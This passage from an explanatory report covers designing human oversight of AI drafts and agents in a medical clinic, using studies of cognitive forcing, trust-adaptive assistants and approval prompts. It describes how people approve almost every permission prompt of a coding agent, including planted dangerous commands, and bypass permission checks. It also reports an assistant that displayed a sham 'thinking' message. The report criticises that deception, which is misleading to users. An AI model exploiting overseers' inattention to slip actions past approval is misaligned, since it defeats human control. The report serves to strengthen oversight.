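| 1.1: Past false alarms lead her to ignore right flags | Levels of urgency, with the share of recent flags at each level that were right | She dismisses urgent messages with a lower level | Weak: Fregosi and colleagues tested labels on logic puzzles |
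| 1.2: Skimming 30 unflagged messages takes ten minutes | Unflagged messages in order of estimated urgency | She never reaches the bottom of the list | None: a reasoned guess |
| 3.1: Reading the full record takes five minutes | The source sentence beside each statement, and a list of unused documents | She takes the sources as proof without reading them | Moderate for evidence people can check, but from other tasks (Fok and Weld); none for links alone |
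| 4.2: She sees the draft before forming her own view | Relevant facts and hints first, then a draft based on her advice | The hints steer her too | Weak: eight pilots used each version (Zhang and colleagues) |
| 5.1 to 5.4: Checks rarely find a fault | The current prescription beside the dose in the draft | The medicine list is out of date | Moderate, but from mazes and trivia (Vasconcelos and colleagues; Fok and Weld) |
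| 5.1 to 5.4: Checks rarely find a fault | Confidence that varies between drafts | She misses errors marked as high confidence | Weak: people follow the labels, right or wrong (Fregosi and colleagues) |
| She overestimates what the software checks | A specific limitation beside the step it affects | She stops noticing it | Weak: inconsistent effects on trust, with reliance not measured (Ventura and colleagues) |

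## When the interface should make the person decide

All of these displays work only if the doctor looks at them. If she sends a draft after four seconds, she may not notice the current prescription beside it. The software can instead change when and how she decides, for example by hiding the draft until she has chosen the advice. Designs like this take more of her time and patience than a display does, so the clinic should save them for the rows of the reliance map where mistakes do the most harm.

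### Answering, waiting or asking first

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision so that the person thinks the case through. Clinicians did this before AI, with checklists, pauses before settling on a diagnosis, and rules requiring a doctor to exclude an alternative first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) introduced the idea to AI-assisted decisions. They suspected that people seldom weigh each recommendation and its explanation, and instead rely on a general impression of how good the AI is.

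"To Trust or to Think" (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three designs. In one, people answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals. For each one, they picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in three-quarters of the meals. For comparison, participants also worked without AI or with designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation at once.

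| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut over-reliance by a quarter, but people still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than they would have without the AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that participants also made less use of correct advice. By a rough calculation from the published averages, accuracy on the meals the AI got right was 72% when the suggestion appeared immediately and 67% with forcing. Participants followed the AI's whole suggestion, both ingredient and replacement, about as often with forcing as without it (26% against 30% when the AI was wrong, not a significant difference).

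The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so a clinic could choose between them on practical grounds. A 30-second wait on each of 40 messages would take 20 minutes of the doctor's day. A button takes only a click, but a doctor who never clicks it gets nothing from the good drafts. Answering first takes as long as she needs to think, but she should be doing that thinking at step 4.2 anyway. It also records her first answer, which the clinic needs in order to measure her reliance. Answering first doesn't fully protect her from the AI's influence, since the skewed AI in von Felten and colleagues' experiment came to affect people's first answers too.

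Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the ones that showed the AI's suggestion at once. They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, but those differences were not significant. Participants who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse on the meals it got wrong, which is more worrying for a clinic. Doctors' preferences are therefore as poor a guide here as they are for confidence displays.

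Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. This was true of the full decision, where only the first group improved significantly when the AI was wrong. But both groups improved about equally at identifying the ingredient, one from 8% to 29% and the other from 9% to 26%. Forcing might therefore still help a doctor who dislikes extra thinking catch obvious errors.

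### Six mechanisms compared

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) later compared more ways of getting people to think. Its 108 participants judged which of two meals would better keep a diabetic person's blood sugar stable. For each of 20 pairs, they chose alone, saw the AI's choice and could switch, then saw one of six additions and could switch again. Eighteen people tried each addition.

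| What participants saw or did | Effect on the accuracy of their choices |
|---|---|
| Read a text explanation | Contradictory results |
| Saw the foods labelled in the pictures | Contradictory results |
| Saw confidence levels for the AI and for themselves | Improved |
| Entered their own confidence and guessed the AI's | No significant gain |
| Answered questions written by the AI | Contradictory results |
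| Saw a chart of their own and the AI's past results | Contradictory results |

The paper reports four of the six inconsistently. For example, the abstract reports a significant gain from text explanations, but the detailed results report one from the labelled pictures instead. Confidence levels are the only addition the paper consistently reports as improving accuracy. It also reports that they helped people follow right advice and resist wrong advice, but gives no rates for either.

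Even that result may not carry over to real work. GPT-4o estimated the participant's confidence level, defined as how likely that person was to choose correctly, and Chen and colleagues gave the model the right answer when it made the estimate. A clinic couldn't do this for a new message, because nobody would know the right answer yet.

The rest of the data show why people might need help. Participants could hardly tell good advice from bad, even though they had all answered alone before seeing the AI's choice. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched in 200 of 481 cases (42%).

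Everyone answered first, so the experiment tests only what the six additions contribute after that first answer. One participant who had to enter confidence ratings said they had already made up their mind "by the third phase". The study had 18 people for each addition, so it could detect only large effects. It gives the clinic little reason to add a set of reflective questions after a hidden draft.

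### Changing the help as trust changes

Making the doctor stop before every draft wastes her time when she already doubts the software. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had an AI assistant vary its behaviour with the user's trust instead. Lay people answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems. On each, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final choice, learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

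The ratings predicted what people did on the next problem. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Across the three versions of the experiment, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. That is far stronger than the link between self-rated and actual reliance described earlier, but it was calculated from averages for each level of trust, which smooth out differences between individuals.

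The assistant added reasons in favour of its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Most of the experiments simulated the AI, but one used LLaMA 3.1, a small language model, with 30 lay people in each group. The figures below cover problems where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

| Trust before the problem | Measure | Assistant didn't adapt | Assistant adapted |
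|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Right advice rejected | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 | Wrong advice accepted | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Below 5 or above 8 | Right final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |

With the simulated AI, these adaptations improved accuracy by 8% to 20% when trust was low or high. Timing seems to matter, because showing the same material on every problem helped less. Doctors who always saw supporting explanations were less accurate than doctors who saw none. Part of the benefit of supporting explanations may have come from the delay, since people who saw one had to wait 15 seconds before deciding.

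A pause can help even without an explanation. In another test, a 10-second wait between seeing the advice and deciding reduced over-reliance among people with high trust. For people with low trust, the assistant showed a "thinking" message for 10 seconds before answering, although it was doing no extra work. This did not reduce under-reliance, and even if it had, a clinic would have good reason not to mislead its staff this way.

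All of this depends on knowing how much the person trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of each session, such as using how often the AI had been right in the last five problems. The best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with the trust people reported. No method detected moments of low or high trust with an F1 score above 0.5. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of such moments a method finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

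Estimating trust would be even harder at the clinic, because the five methods used the right answer to each problem, which the doctor seldom learns. Asking her to rate her trust after every message would mean 40 ratings a day, and she might worry about who would read them. As Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge, high trust is also not always a mistake, because the AI may be much more accurate than the person. The clinic would do better to vary the help according to the message. The interface could make her stop and decide when a draft changes a dose or concerns a child, however much she trusts the software that day.

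### Agents that choose their own steps

So far, the analyst has been able to list the contact points in advance, but this isn't possible with an AI agent, a system that uses tools to take actions such as running programs or sending messages. Suppose the clinic gives an agent the day's requests for repeat prescriptions. It may renew one, but for another it may find that a blood test is overdue, book the test, shorten the prescription and write to the patient. Nobody knows which steps it will take until it has read the record.

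The analyst can still list the kinds of actions the agent can take and the moments when a person can step in. The doctor might approve a plan before the agent starts, approve a single action, answer the agent's question, interrupt it, or reverse something it has done.

In plan review, the agent sets out its intended steps and the person approves or changes them. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested this in a simulation with 248 people and six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying by credit card. The agents worked well when the plan was good and users helped carry it out where necessary. But plans that only seemed plausible easily led users to misjudge how far to trust the agent.

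At the clinic, "Check the medicine list, renew the prescription, tell the patient" is a sensible plan, but it could lead to the wrong dose if the list is out of date. A doctor who reads the plan can catch a misunderstood request or a missing step, but not errors in facts the agent has yet to look up, so the doctor also needs a chance to stop the actions that matter most.

A preview gives her that chance by showing exactly what is about to happen. For a prescription, it should show the patient, the old dose, the new dose and the pharmacy, since "Send prescription?" gives her nothing to check. She must also be able to change what the preview shows, as Johnson and colleagues learned with their robot.

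If an action can be reversed, the agent can go ahead without asking, and the software can keep the earlier version for a person to restore. This works only if somebody notices the mistake in time. The clinic could use Yocco's matrix of impact and reversibility to sort the agent's actions.

| What the agent does | Can someone reverse it? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Books a blood test | Yes, until the appointment | Undo |
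| Changes the medicine list | Yes, until someone acts on the new entry | Undo, with the old entry still visible |
| Sends a prescription to the pharmacy | Only until the patient collects it | Preview |
| Gives a patient medical advice | Only until the patient reads it | Preview |

Holding each message for ten minutes before sending it would give the doctor time to cancel it, but the doctor would then accept messages by doing nothing.

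### How often people approve without looking

The best evidence on what people do with approval prompts comes from studies of programming. At the time of these studies, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

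Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors users catch. The most common reason for interrupting was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context (32%), while 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible.

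In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to use the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused it.

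Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they read a plan more carefully than a request to run one command. But some of those rejections must have been matters of preference, so the figure doesn't show how many faulty plans users approved.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. But the result is too lopsided for those reservations to explain entirely, and it fits how other users behave. People who find prompts a nuisance will turn them off if they can, and some 62% of these users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for the most powerful kind of command.

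### Why extra confirmations weaken the others

When a clinic adds a confirmation for a new risk, people may pay less attention to all the others. Anthropic's test supports this. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of the fall could be due to tiredness, or to differences between testers who saw the command early and those who saw it late.

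If people refuse fewer dangerous actions mostly because they get more prompts, they can catch more errors with a short list of confirmations than with a long one, even though the short list leaves out some dangerous actions. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions, 20 of them dangerous. If it asks for approval every time and the person refuses 5% of the dangerous ones, they catch one. Suppose it instead asks only about the 25 actions with the highest expected loss, and 15 of those are dangerous. If the person refuses 17% of those 15, they catch two or three. At these rates, the short list does better as long as it contains more than about 30% of the dangerous actions (5 ÷ 17).

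Reversibility alone can greatly shorten the list for some agents. Anthropic used an AI model to classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, and the classifier labeled only 0.8% of them irreversible. Almost half of the actions came from software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. An agent that writes to patients all day would take irreversible actions far more often, so the clinic would also have to rank those actions by likely harm.

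The same reasoning applies to the doctor's drafts. In the reliance map, sending wrong drafts loses 500 points per 1,000 messages. If a 30-second wait before each draft cut that loss by a quarter, in line with Buçinca and colleagues' result, it would save 125 points and take more than eight hours. Suppose 100 of the drafts start or change a medicine and account for 400 of the 500 points. Making her wait only for those would save 100 points and take 50 minutes. Having her choose the dose before she sees the draft would probably use that time better than waiting.

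Ranking also shows where forcing is the wrong remedy. The flag has the highest loss in the map, but nearly all of it comes from correct flags that the doctor ignores, and delaying a flag or hiding it behind a button would make the problem worse. Instead, when she tries to close her inbox, the software could list any flagged messages she hasn't opened and have her open each one or give a reason for leaving it. This would interrupt her once a day rather than at every flag. The clinic would need to test this suggestion to see whether she began to dismiss the list as well.

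### When to move the task instead

Even with the short list in the example above, 17 or 18 of the 20 dangerous actions still go ahead. Forcing people to decide works better in experiments, but three-quarters of the loss from the doctor's drafts would remain. If that is too much, the clinic should change who does the task, or when, before it adds another prompt.

Mechanical checks are the easiest to move from the person to software. A prompt that asks the doctor whether she has compared the dose with the medicine list interrupts her for every draft, and she may answer "yes" out of habit. Looking up a medicine suits a small, transparent AI component, and ordinary software could then compare the two doses and stop her only when they differ. If three drafts in 100 had a mismatch, she would see three prompts instead of 100, each with a specific problem to resolve. The pharmacist or the receptionist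 would still need to keep the list up to date.

A prompt also doesn't help when the person has no time to respond to it properly. If the doctor approves prescriptions in the four seconds between appointments, a better preview may take up two of those seconds without improving the decision. The clinic could have the agent save these approvals for a half-hour set aside to review them, or give them to a pharmacist who has the time and the knowledge.

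A person's approval may add nothing when an action does little harm and is easy to reverse. For example, a clinic's agent can book blood tests by itself while someone at the clinic reviews a sample of the bookings each week. Anthropic moved most approvals of its coding agent's actions to an automated check, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The remaining option is to take the AI out of the step. Suppose planted errors show that the doctor still sends half of the drafts with a wrong dose for a child, even when she has to choose the dose first. The clinic could turn off drafts for those messages and have her write the replies, but it should do this only for kinds of message where the AI is often wrong. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people without AI did better than people with forcing on the meals the AI got wrong, but worse over all the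 meals. By a rough calculation from the same averages, the AI would have had to be wrong on more than half of the meals before participants did better without it. The threshold would be lower for a doctor, who is far better at her own job than those participants were at judging carbohydrates. Writing the replies would also take her longer, and the clinic would have to allow time for that.
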